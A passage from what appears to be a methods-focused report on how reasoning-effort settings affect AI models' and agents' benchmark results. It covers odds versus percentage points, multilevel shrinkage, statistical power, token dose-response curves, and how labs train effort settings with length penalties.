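Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi (2027), in *DOUBTBENCH*, used pairing on a much larger scale. They tested whether telling a model to doubt itself improves its answers, or whether such prompts work only because they usually also tell the model to check its answers. They gave six small open models the same 6,400 tasks under several prompts, and compared "doubt yourself and check" with "check" alone. The added doubt changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.6 points, raising it in three models and lowering it in three. A test on 20 tickets would not detect effects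 this small. Averaging over the six models would also have hidden them, since the gains and losses largely cancel.

Their design also includes a difference in differences. They repeated the comparison with prompts that additionally asked for visible reasoning steps. The added doubt helped four of the six models without that request but only two with it, so its effect depended on both the model and the rest of the prompt.

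### Points, odds, floors and ceilings

Whether two models gained equally also depends on the scale. On the Rails tickets, Sol's success rate rose from 18% to 28% and Muse's from 10% to 20%. Both gained 10 percentage points, but relative to their starting rates, Sol improved by about 56% and Muse by 100%.

Statisticians often compare rates using odds, the number of successes per failure. Sol's odds rose from 11 to 49 up to 17 to 43, which multiplied them by 1.76. Muse's rose from 6 to 54 up to 12 to 48, which multiplied them by 2.25. This multiplier is the odds ratio. Logistic regression, the standard method for outcomes that are either success or failure, works with logarithms of odds, and on that scale Muse gained about 0.81 and Sol 0.57. Muse even gained slightly more than Astra, whose odds rose by a factor of 2.12, although Astra's gain in points was nearly twice as large. (With so few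 runs, chance could easily account for all of these differences. The ranking would still depend on the scale if the rates were exact.)

The choice between percentage points and odds depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to pay for a higher setting can use points, which measure how many more tasks the agent will finish. Someone studying whether two models respond alike may prefer odds, because a 10-point improvement means something different at 5% than at 50%. It is misleading to test for an interaction on one scale and describe it as a fact about the models, because a contrast that disappears on another scale reflects the models' starting levels as much as their response to effort.

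Some contrasts hold on both scales. From medium to max on SWE-Serve, the three GPT models gained more than the two Claude models on either scale, with odds ratios between 2.2 and 3.0 for the GPT models and of 1.3 and 1.4 for the Claude models. If one model truly improved and another truly got worse, no change of scale could make their responses equal. In the Rails test, only Gemini might have gotten worse, but its loss of three runs is well within chance.

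Luna's odds ratio has no finite value because its odds at medium were zero, so the result of testing whether all nine odds ratios are equal depends on how the method handles that zero. A standard shortcut adds half a run to each of Luna's four counts and gives a Q of about 11, well below the threshold. Comparing the fit of two logistic regressions, one with a common effect and one without, gives about 24, far above it. The second method is more trustworthy here because the shortcut gives Luna's result almost no weight. Without Luna, neither method shows any sign of a difference.

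A small gain shows little about how a model responds to reasoning if the model is at a floor, where it hardly ever succeeds at any setting, or at a ceiling, where it has little room to improve. Ruby on Rails (2026) also tested agents on 21 easier tasks, where Grok 4.6 scored 83% at its default setting and so could not have gained more than 17 points. On the feature tickets it started at 15%, which left room for a gain of 85 points.

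Two model families that respond identically to extra reasoning can appear to gain different amounts when one scores near 0% or 100%. Suppose extra reasoning triples the odds of success for two models, raising one from 50% to 75% and the other from 95% to 98%. In percentage points, the first appears to gain about eight times as much. A weaker model can also appear to gain less, since one that starts at 1% and triples its odds gains only two points. This floor effect may explain GPT-5.5's flat results on the hardest FrontierCode tasks, where it scored near 5% at every setting. However, tripling the odds from 5% would raise the score to about 14%, and that test should have been able to detect such a gain.

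Converting to odds corrects for some of this, but it can't recover information the test didn't collect. If a model solves every task at both settings, its results are compatible with any effect of reasoning that isn't harmful. Testers can avoid the problem by choosing tasks that each model solves between 20% and 80% of the time at low effort. This is hard to do with a single set of tasks for nine models of very different ability.

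### A slope for every model

Analyzing each model alone makes every estimate noisy, and pooling them all assumes away the differences in question. Multilevel models fall between these extremes. They give each AI model its own gain (its slope, in the language of regression) and treat those gains as draws from a common distribution:

gain of a model = average gain + departure of its family + departure of the model itself

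The multilevel model uses the data to estimate how large the true departures typically are. The estimate is near zero if the gains vary no more than run-to-run noise would produce, and larger if they vary more.

A simplified version without the family level, fitted to the nine Rails gains, gives an average gain of 8.6 points and a typical deviation from it of 7.4 points. Each model's estimated gain moves toward the average, and it moves more when that model's data are noisier. Luna's drops from 27 points to 20 and Astra's from 18 to 13, while Fable's rises from 0 to 5 and Gemini's from −5 to 2. The gap between Astra and Fable shrinks from 18 points to about 8.

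This pull toward the average, called shrinkage, corrects for a predictable bias. The model with the highest measured gain probably has a large true gain but also had some luck that won't repeat. If a model really is unusual, shrinkage understates how unusual. Shrinkage also depends on an estimate of how far models depart from the average, and nine models are too few to estimate this well. Without Luna, the estimated spread is zero, and the other eight models all shrink to the same 5.7 points.

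Multilevel models can also predict the gain of an untested model. The average gain of 8.6 points has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 15, so effort probably helps on average. A prediction interval is wider because it must also cover how much models differ from that average. For the true gain of a tenth model, it runs from about −11 to 28 points. If we average the models within each of the six families, the prediction interval for a seventh family's result is about −16 to 28. The Rails test alone therefore hardly narrows down how much an untested lab's model would gain. Both intervals assume that the new model or family resembles those already tested, which is doubtful if it was trained in a new way.

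In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, software for fitting multilevel models to AI evaluations. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, used a similar approach to study reasoning length, though in models answering questions rather than working as agents. Bogdan hypothesized that longer reasoning lowers answer quality on questions where a model can't tell how reliable its own evidence is, such as forecasts of one-off events and open-ended dilemmas. Seven models answered 45 questions, some of this kind and some with definite answers, five times at each of five reasoning lengths, giving 7,875 responses.

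The regression gave each model its own starting level and its own response to reasoning length, with an interaction between length and question type. Bogdan registered two criteria for success before collecting the data. The interaction had to be negative with a probability above 95%, and the implied drop in accuracy on the uncertain questions had to exceed 6 points. The estimated drop was 17.3 points, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 25.5, while the questions with definite answers showed no such drop.

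The drop was clear in the medium-sized and larger open models, less certain in the two leading commercial ones, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. Bogdan says the theory predicts this variation, but the evidence for that claim is much weaker than the evidence for the interaction itself. Every model answered dozens of questions covering both types, but the comparison by model strength rests on only seven models, which also differ in many other ways.

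### A moderator study with shopping agents

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments designed to show how reasoning changes another effect in agents. In a simulated online grocery store, agents were asked to buy one of two products in each of six categories. Some agents saw one product already selected, and others saw a message that one product had the highest customer satisfaction. Marketing researchers call such cues nudges. A third group saw no nudge.

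The agents ran on six models, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Half the agents had reasoning turned off and half had it set to high. With 100 agents for every combination of model, nudge and reasoning setting, 3,600 agents made 21,600 choices. Halimeh and colleagues randomly assigned agents to the three groups, and within each group they nudged half toward one set of products and half toward the other. An agent unaffected by the nudge would therefore pick the nudged product half the time on average, whatever its tastes. In a preliminary check, high reasoning raised the models' accuracy at counting letters in words from 80% to 99%, which confirmed that the setting had an effect.

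The outcome here is a choice rather than success at a task, but the statistics are the same. Reasoning moderates a nudge if the nudge's effect differs between the two reasoning settings. In the pooled analysis, reasoning moderated both nudges, in opposite directions.

| Nudge | Chose the nudged product, no reasoning | High reasoning | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% | 0.51 |
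| Customer satisfaction message | 96% | 98% | 1.71 |

The two interactions are nearly equal in size on the log-odds scale, at −0.63 and +0.59, and both intervals exclude zero. In percentage points, the drop from 92% to 86% is three times the rise from 96% to 98%. Someone designing a shop would notice the drop but probably not the rise.

Halimeh and colleagues then added the provider and the size of the model to their regression and found the interactions almost unchanged. The added terms allow families to differ in how often they choose the target product, but the regression still treats the effect of reasoning as the same for every family, as the regression above would if it included the GPT term but not the product term. The result therefore does not fully support their conclusion that the effects are robust to differences between model families. Testing whether families respond differently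 would require a three-way interaction between nudge, reasoning and provider.

Their exploratory analysis comes closer to this question. They refitted the regression separately for each provider, size and model, and found large differences that the averages had hidden. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning lowered the share of agents that kept the preselected product from 84% to 48%. Because the six models were equally represented, this 36-point drop is enough to lower the overall average by 6 points, which is the entire pooled change. In GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning raised the share that followed the satisfaction message from 91% to 99%, while the larger GPT-5.4 showed no such increase. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning weakens the preselection mainly in larger models and strengthens the satisfaction message mainly in smaller ones. A comparison of providers would have averaged out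 the difference between the two OpenAI models.

They rightly call these patterns tentative, because they had no hypothesis about size before seeing the data and had only three models of each size. Concluding that two fits differ because only one shows an effect would also be the mistake Gelman and Stern described, since separate fits do not test the difference between them.

Ceiling effects also make families harder to compare. Every choice by Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the satisfaction message at both reasoning settings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 100% with the preselected products. Reasoning could not have made Sonnet more responsive to the message, so its results can't show whether Claude models differ from the others in this respect. Ordinary logistic regression can't produce a finite estimate when a group reaches 100%, for the same reason that Luna's odds ratio has no finite value.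 Halimeh and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which produces a finite estimate by starting from mild assumptions about plausible effect sizes, but they warn that the estimates for these groups partly reflect those assumptions. They also suggest that the larger models showed no stronger response to the satisfaction message because those models already followed it almost every time.

### How many runs, and how many comparisons

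Measuring a contrast between two models' gains takes far more runs than measuring one gain. A gain is the difference between two groups of runs, with and without reasoning, so a contrast involves four groups. With equal numbers of runs in each group, the contrast has about 1.4 times the standard error of a single gain. Matching the precision of the single gain takes twice as many runs in each group, or four times as many in total. If one model gains 20 points and the other gains 10, the contrast is half the size of the larger gain, and measuring it with the same precision relative to its size takes sixteen times as many runs.

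Suppose two models each succeed about 30% of the time, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual significance threshold. Detecting an 18-point gain in one model takes about 100 runs per setting. Detecting an 18-point difference between the two models' gains takes about 200 runs per setting for each model, and a 10-point difference takes about 660. For Fable alone, 200 runs at each of its two settings would have cost around $5,600 at the prices in the Rails test. These figures again assume that the runs are independent. A tester with that budget should spend as much as possible on new tickets rather than repeats.

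The Rails test used 60 runs per setting. If Astra's true advantage over Fable were exactly the 18 points measured, a test of that size would detect it about one time in three. The measured contrast would have to be at least 24 points to be significant, so every significant result would overstate the true difference. Significant contrasts between families in small tests therefore deserve some suspicion, especially if nobody would have reported a null result.

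Nine models also make 36 pairs to compare. If all the models had the same gain, nearly two pairs would still exceed the usual threshold on average. On the Rails counts, five pairs differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, and all five include Luna. A strict correction for testing 36 pairs raises the threshold to about 3.2 standard errors. Only the difference between Luna and Gemini passes, at 3.23, and it fails once the calculation corrects for Luna's zero. Splitting the runs further by type of ticket, programming language or length of task would add many more comparisons with fewer runs in each. The simplest protection against chance findings is Bogdan's approach of naming one interaction in advance, with a minimum size. Halimeh and colleagues set no minimum size, but they predicted the direction of both interactions and labeled their splits by provider, size and model as exploratory.

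With enough data, software can search for moderators automatically. A causal forest, a method associated with Stefan Wager and Susan Athey, builds many decision trees, each of which splits the cases into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible. The method uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, so patterns found by chance in the first part tend to disappear in the second.

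This could work well for tasks, because a benchmark with 500 tasks, each run at low and high effort, has 500 cases that differ in the number of files to change, the length of the description, the quality of the existing tests and the agent's success rate at low effort. If extra reasoning helps mainly on tasks that involve several files, a forest has a good chance of detecting this, and the held-back tasks can confirm it.

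The method can't do the same for families, because the Rails test covered only six, and setting half of them aside leaves three to learn from. More runs would measure each family's average gain more precisely, but there would still be only six averages to explain, and many features could explain them equally well. For example, three of the six labs might publish their models' weights or sell their own cloud computing. Even if a feature shared by three labs has nothing to do with reasoning, there is a one in ten chance that it will perfectly separate the three families with the largest gains from the three with the smallest. Anyone who tries ten such features should expect about one to fit perfectly.

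## How much extra reasoning each setting produces

Moving from medium to max rarely adds the same amount of reasoning in two models, so their gains from that change aren't directly comparable. In the Rails test, the top setting multiplied the reasoning per step several times over for OpenAI's models but barely changed it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that gets a larger dose of extra reasoning may gain more even if it makes no better use of each token.

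### What the settings control

"High" and "max" are labels rather than quantities, and companies attach them to different things.

| Models | Control | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Effort label | How much the model reasons |
| Claude | Effort label | All output, including tool calls |
| Gemini 2.5 | Number of tokens | Upper limit on reasoning tokens |
| Gemini 3 and later | Thinking level | Maximum depth of reasoning |
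| DeepSeek | On/off switch and three levels | Whether and how much the model reasons |

OpenAI describes its effort setting as guidance on how much to think, and its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any setting. A separate limit caps total output, including reasoning. A response that reaches this cap stops, sometimes before the model has written anything visible, and the user still pays for the reasoning.

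Claude's effort setting affects its actions as well as its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control*, Claude checks more of its work at higher levels and may redo what failed before it replies. A count of reasoning tokens would therefore miss the extra actions a Claude agent takes at higher levels.

Developers using Gemini 2.5 set a budget, which Google Cloud defines as an upper limit on reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 replaced the budget with a level. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* explains that the level controls the maximum depth of reasoning and that the model treats levels as relative guidelines, not guaranteed amounts. This might explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash barely reasoned more in the Rails test. If it seldom reached the maximum at medium, raising the maximum would change little.

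DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* page lists an on/off switch and three levels: low, high and max. The service also accepts other companies' labels and converts them to its own. The Chinese version of the page, *思考模式*, shows that medium and xhigh both become high. A tester who moved DeepSeek from medium to xhigh would run the same setting twice, and might conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help it.

Software between the tester and the model can cause the same problem. Pydantic's library lets developers send one label to many companies' models. Pydantic's *Thinking* shows that the library converts "high" to a budget of 16,384 tokens for older Claude models and 24,576 for Gemini 2.5, but passes the word itself to GPT models. If a model lacks a level, the library substitutes the closest one. Mistral's Small 4 has only one level of reasoning, so every setting from minimal to max has the same effect.

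The default effort setting can also differ between models from the same lab. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a tester who upgrades without specifying a setting lowers the effort by one level.

### The token counts behind the labels

Models produce very different amounts of reasoning even when each is configured for its full reasoning capability. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models configured this way the same questions from nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 24 million reasoning tokens, GPT-5.2 wrote 34 million, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 208 million.

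GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both correctly answered one competition problem about a lottery using a similar method, but GPT-5.2 wrote about 500 reasoning tokens and Gemini wrote more than 11,000. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price is 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but using it to answer all the questions cost 22% more.

Those were single questions, but agents show the same pattern. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, publishes scores and token counts for several models at each effort setting, on tasks taken from real sessions in its editor. GPT-5.5 at extra high used 17,905 tokens per task, slightly fewer than Claude Fable 5 used at low (18,882). Their scores at those settings were 64.3% and 64.2%. With both models at low, Fable led by 15 points.

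Labs also split text into tokens differently, so token counts from two labs are only roughly comparable. Comparing one model's counts across settings avoids this problem.

### Gain per doubling

A simple way to allow for dose is to divide each gain by the number of times the reasoning doubled:

doublings = log₂(tokens at the higher setting / tokens at the lower setting)

gain per doubling = gain / doublings

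An eightfold increase is three doublings, and a 60% increase is about two-thirds of one. The Rails results then look quite different.

| Model | Gain, in points | Increase in reasoning per step | Doublings | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.7 | 3 to 8 times | 1.6 to 3 | 9 to 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.3 | 3 to 8 times | 1.6 to 3 | 6 to 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0 | 3 to 8 times | 1.6 to 3 | 3 to 6 |
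| Claude Opus 5 | 6.7 | 1.6 times | 0.68 | 10 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.25 times | 0.32 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −5.0 | 1.03 times | 0.04 | −117 |

Astra gained almost three times as many points as Opus 5, but the two gained about the same per doubling, and Opus gained more per doubling than Sol. Much of the apparent difference between Astra and Opus may therefore come from how much extra reasoning each one did. That doesn't explain the result for Claude Fable 5.1, which cost Kryukov and colleagues twice as much at max and gained nothing.

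These figures are rough. Gemini's is meaningless because dividing by a near-zero increase in reasoning turns three lost runs into a large drop per doubling. Opus's increase was also small, which magnifies the noise in its result. The standard error of its gain was 8.2 points, or 12 points per doubling, so the 95% interval runs from about −14 to 34. The data are compatible with Astra and Opus responding equally to each doubling, but also with one responding much more.

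The calculation also assumes that success rises with the logarithm of the tokens, so that every doubling adds the same number of points. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) provides a test. The researchers stopped the open model Qwen3-14B at fixed points in its reasoning on 500 multiple-choice questions and had it answer. It was right 60.0% of the time after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. The first two doublings added an average of 5.4 points each, and the next two added 2.9. Opus began at high effort and Astra at medium, so if their gains shrink in the same way, Opus may have been on a flatter part of its curve.

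### Tokens per step and tokens per task

The Rails figures measure reasoning per step, but higher effort can also change the number of steps. Luna went from 19 steps per run to 90. If its reasoning per step rose 3 to 8 times, its reasoning per run rose roughly 14 to 38 times. Its gain per doubling of reasoning would then be 5 to 7 points measured per run, compared with 9 to 17 measured per step.

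In Cursor's results, whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 increased its reasoning more depends on whether tokens are counted per step or per task. Between their lowest and highest settings, the two models gained similar amounts, 15.5 and 16.5 points respectively. GPT-5.5's tokens per step rose 1.9 times and Opus's only 1.4 times, so by this measure Opus gained almost twice as many points per doubling of tokens. But Opus also went from 29 steps to 96, while GPT-5.5 went from 24 to 46. Tokens per task therefore rose 4.8 times for Opus and 3.6 times for GPT-5.5, and by this measure GPT-5.5 gained slightly more per doubling.

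Opus 5's 60% figure in the Rails test may also understate its extra reasoning if it took more steps at max. Cost covers the whole run, but it is an imperfect check because it includes the price of rereading the prompt at every step. Astra gained 13 points per doubling of cost and Opus 5 gained 11, so the two still look similar.

### Why adjusting for tokens can add bias

The tester chooses only the setting, while the number of tokens is an outcome of the run and depends on how hard the task is and how well the attempt is going. This is a reason against comparing individual runs that used the same number of tokens, or adding tokens to the regression as another variable.

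Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. At low effort, an agent writes 10,000 tokens on an easy task and 20,000 on a hard one. High effort doubles both amounts and raises the success rate from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 20% to 30% on hard ones. An analyst who compared only the 20,000-token runs would be comparing hard tasks at low effort with easy tasks at high effort. Success would appear to rise from 20% to 90%, a gain of 70 points, when the true gain is 10.

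Adjusting for token count can also hide a real gain. If a higher effort setting helps only by making a model write more, holding the number of tokens fixed removes the benefit the tester wanted to measure.

Carlon and colleagues found a related problem in real data. On a set of difficult science questions, only 19% of Qwen3-14B's runs were still reasoning after 8,192 tokens. Accuracy improved with length when they counted every run, but it stayed flat or moved erratically among the runs still going, because those runs were not a random sample of the questions. Comparing repeated runs of a single question controls for difficulty, but an attempt may still run long because it has gone wrong. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning token counts for the same model and question varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

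Gain per doubling avoids this bias because it divides one average change by another, and the tester's choice of setting produced both. But it measures the effect of tokens only if the setting affects results solely by changing the number of tokens. With Claude, for example, the setting also changes how often the model checks its work, and a check may help more than the same number of tokens spent on other reasoning.

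### Drawing the whole curve

A dose-response curve, which plots a model's average success against its average tokens at every setting, is more informative than any single ratio. Cursor's data are sufficient to plot this curve for several models. The table below gives only the two ends of each curve, with tokens counted per task.

| Model | Tokens, lowest to highest setting | Score | Gain, in points | Gain per doubling |
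|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13,164 → 62,989 | 48.3% → 64.8% | 16.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4,923 → 17,905 | 48.8% → 64.3% | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17,028 → 93,485 | 47.7% → 61.2% | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22,726 → 77,370 | 54.3% → 63.8% | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18,882 → 63,842 | 64.2% → 72.9% | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21,211 → 40,280 | 41.5% → 49.0% | 7.5 | 8.1 |

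Sonnet 4.6 gained the fewest points but nearly the most per doubling of tokens, because its highest effort setting less than doubled its token use. Sonnet 5 gained almost twice as many points, but its token use increased much more. It therefore responds better to effort than Sonnet 4.6 when measured by total points gained, but worse when measured per doubling.

Gains shrank at higher settings. GPT-5.5 gained 12 points per doubling from low to medium, but only 4 per doubling from high to extra high. Fable 5 gained 5.6 points from low to medium and 3.1 over the next three settings combined.

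Full curves also show when two models can't be compared at equal token counts. GPT-5.5 used between 5,000 and 18,000 tokens and Fable between 19,000 and 64,000, so their ranges don't overlap. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 do overlap, between about 13,000 and 18,000 tokens. In that range, Opus gained about 8 points per doubling of tokens and GPT-5.5 gained about 4, although Opus started 14 points lower and had more room to improve. Cursor warns that small differences in its scores may not be meaningful, and this comparison rests on gains of 4.4 and 1.7 points.

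### The same length at different settings

In OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, Carlon and colleagues found that answers from completed low- or medium-effort reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. For each question, they measured how long the model reasoned at the lower effort, cut its high-effort reasoning off at that length, and took the answer to which it then gave the highest probability. A curve of success against tokens can therefore wrongly suggest that a low-effort run is just a high-effort run that stopped sooner.

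Most of lower effort's advantage at 512 tokens came from cases where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. When neither had finished, the differences were smaller and mixed. High effort could reach a higher final accuracy if it had time to finish. The setting therefore changes when a model commits to an answer as well as how much it writes, so a thousand tokens at low effort are not equivalent to the first thousand at high effort.

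The same study shows that asking for a particular length is a poor way to control how much a model reasons. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to keep its reasoning within limits ranging from 512 to 16,384 tokens. On the science questions, the median length changed by only 5%. An instruction to be concise and settle on a usable answer early worked better on the 500 general questions, raising accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. All the questions were multiple-choice and the model had no tools, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents.

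### When a higher setting adds almost nothing

The same change of setting can also add a lot of reasoning on one task and almost none on another. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning problem. On simple arithmetic, high effort produced almost the same number of reasoning tokens as low effort. The setting had a larger effect on problems that already took more reasoning, but even there the effect was small compared with the differences between tasks.

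Hu and Wang conclude that effort sets an upper limit on reasoning, and that the models learned in training how much to reason about each problem within that limit. They mainly asked whether models reason longest about the problems that take people longest. The models did, to about the same degree at all three settings, which fits the idea that training fixes how models divide their reasoning between problems.

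However, easy problems would give the same result without any ceiling, because a model that has finished a sum has little left to reason about. In Carlon and colleagues' study, the same two models responded to the setting on harder questions, and lower-effort runs often reached a conclusion while high-effort runs were still going. A strict ceiling would have cut runs off partway through instead of leading them to finish early. "Ceiling" may therefore describe the arithmetic results better than the setting itself.

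Testers need to measure how much reasoning each setting produces on the tasks they are studying. For example, the letter-counting check in the shopping-agent study does not show how much reasoning the high-effort setting added while the agents were shopping.

### "None" may still include reasoning

The low end of the scale varies at least as much as the high end. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested whether models follow the higher-priority instruction when instructions conflict. In the coding part of their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, each task is a short Python problem with 12 style instructions, each with a number showing its priority. One might require indenting with two spaces and another with tabs. The model passes only if the program works and follows the highest-priority instruction in every conflict.

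GPT-5.4's accuracy rose steadily, from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high effort. Both Claude models in the comparison did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, then recovered at medium and high.

Zhang and colleagues found that with reasoning switched off, Claude worked through each conflict in its visible answer before writing the program. At low effort, it did this work in its reasoning tokens instead. A test comparing the "none" and "high" settings would therefore show a smaller gain for Claude, partly because its "none" baseline already included some reasoning.

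Other families besides Claude are affected. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write reasoning-style text in its output when its reasoning budget is zero. Pydantic's library runs models that always reason, such as GPT-6 Astra, at their lowest effort when a developer tries to turn reasoning off, so results labeled "no reasoning" could come from low-effort runs.

Counting all output tokens, visible and hidden, would catch most of these cases, but it would not show how useful the tokens were. On the same coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 typically reasoned for about 1,000 tokens, and the largest Qwen 3.5 model for about 7,000. The Claude and GPT models settled each conflict in one pass, whereas Qwen drafted the program and then rechecked every instruction several times, usually without changing its answer. GPT-5.4 ranked first on these tasks and Qwen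 ninth.

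## How training affects the return on extra reasoning

Training affects both how much a model writes at each effort setting and how much the extra writing helps. Several labs have published enough about their methods to show how this works, though the makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini have said much less.

### Why reinforcement learning produces longer reasoning

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Labs then turn it into a reasoning model using reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as sums with known answers or programs with tests. DeepSeek used one such method, GRPO, for R1 and again for V4.

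The model makes several attempts at the same problem, say eight, and a program checks each final answer. If two are right, they each earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, for an average of 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. GRPO also divides these by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts a little more likely and those in the wrong attempts a little less likely.

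The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. According to Raschka, DeepSeek tried scoring R1's intermediate steps and found it did not help. But suppose both right attempts paused to check a result, and only one of the six wrong attempts did. The advantages of the attempts that checked add up to 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, so the model becomes more likely to check next time. Checking, trying a second method and abandoning a bad approach all take extra tokens. If they lead to right answers often enough, the model's reasoning grows longer even without a reward for length.

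Two limits of this process affect how much a model can later gain from a higher effort setting. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens habits the model already shows at least occasionally. Training also has a maximum length, and an attempt that reaches it before answering usually gets no reward. A model whose training attempts stopped at 50,000 reasoning tokens has had little chance to learn how to use 200,000.

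When a model is trained as an agent, each attempt is a whole run, including the tool calls, and is checked at the end. Training on these runs can teach the model when to stop thinking and look something up, which it can't learn from mathematics problems alone.

### The price of a token

Long reasoning is expensive, so labs often subtract something from the reward for length. In the simplest version, every token has a price:

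average reward = P(success) − price × (tokens / 1,000)

Suppose that 8,000 more tokens would raise a model's success rate from 60% to 70%. If each success earns a reward of 1, this adds 0.10 to the average reward. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, the extra reasoning subtracts 0.08, so the average reward rises by 0.02 and training encourages the extra reasoning. With a penalty of 0.02, it subtracts 0.16, so the average reward falls by 0.06 and training discourages it. The break-even penalty is 0.0125 per thousand tokens.

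A lab can train the same model with both a small and a large penalty per token. If the prompt says "high effort" whenever the penalty is small and "low effort" whenever it is large, the model learns to write more when the prompt says "high effort".

The formula also shows how a lab's choice of prices can create a difference between families. Suppose each doubling of the tokens adds the same amount, b, to the success rate. The length that earns the highest average reward is then:

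best length, in thousands of tokens = b / (price × ln 2)

If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, b is 0.05. The best length is about 7,200 tokens at a price of 0.01 and 14,400 at 0.005. Halving the price doubles the best length and adds 5 points to the success rate, whatever rate the model started from.

Suppose that two labs have models that both gain 5 points per doubling of reasoning. In training, one lab sets the penalty per reasoning token eight times as high for low effort as for high effort, and the other sets it 1.6 times as high. The first model gains 15 points from the higher setting and the second only 3.4, although neither uses tokens more effectively. These ratios are taken from measured increases in reasoning: eight is the upper end of the range for OpenAI's models, and 1.6 is the figure for Claude Opus 5 in the Rails test. Nobody outside the labs knows what penalties, if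 any, produced those increases.

### A better average can include worse results

Training with a smaller penalty per token raises average success only if the model learns to use the extra tokens where they help. Even then, the model may not improve on every task, because the reward doesn't require it to.

Agents cost more to run at higher effort settings even on tasks they can solve at low effort, whereas an ideal model would spend nothing extra on a task it was already sure to solve. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings on tasks that a model solved at all of them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, going from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost of these tasks by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, it multiplied the cost by 4.5 for Sol and 5.3 for Luna.

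Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like an upper limit. This seems to conflict with Hu and Wang's finding that high effort added almost no reasoning on simple arithmetic, but a penalty per token is consistent with both. While success still rises with length, a lower penalty multiplies the best length by the same factor on every task. Once success levels off, the best length stops growing. But a coding agent rarely knows that its patch will pass hidden tests, so it may keep working on a patch that was already good enough.

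The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on how hard the problem is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared low and high reasoning effort in gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems about finding the best explanation for some facts. High effort raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of problems that people found hardest, but gave no advantage on the easiest third.

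A model can fail tasks at a higher reasoning setting that it solved at a lower one. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. All eight models in the study lost at least one task between their lowest and highest settings.

Most of these losses could be luck, since each agent ran each task once per setting. Suppose the earlier model's success rate rises from 60% to 70% on every task. The chance that it succeeds at low effort and then fails at high effort is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. A test of 100 such tasks would show about 18 losses, even though higher effort raised the chance of success on all of them. Sun and colleagues repeated the runs four times on another benchmark and found that losses occurred about as often as chance would predict. A lost task is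 therefore poor evidence that extra reasoning did harm, though the user still paid more for a worse result on that run.

A mismatch between the training reward and what users want could cause real harm. If a lab rewards only passing tests, the reward does not penalize the mistake of rewriting 34 nearby lines. This may be relevant to Claude Opus 5's early peak on FrontierCode.

### How labs build effort settings

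Labs that publish their models' weights have described several ways of creating effort settings.

| Model | What the user sets | What the lab did in training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Low, medium or high | Trained the model to respond to keywords in the system prompt |
| Qwen3 | On/off switch and a token budget | Mixed examples with and without reasoning; no training for the budget |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No reasoning, high or max | Trained specialists with different length penalties, then merged them |
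| Kimi K3 | Low, high or max | Penalized answers over a budget set for each problem, then merged specialists |
| Inkling | A number from 0 to 1 | Charged for each token, with a lower price at higher effort |

**gpt-oss.** OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the reasoning level is set by a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message), and that higher levels make the average reasoning longer. The card doesn't describe the reward, the length penalties or the examples that trained the models to respond to these keywords.

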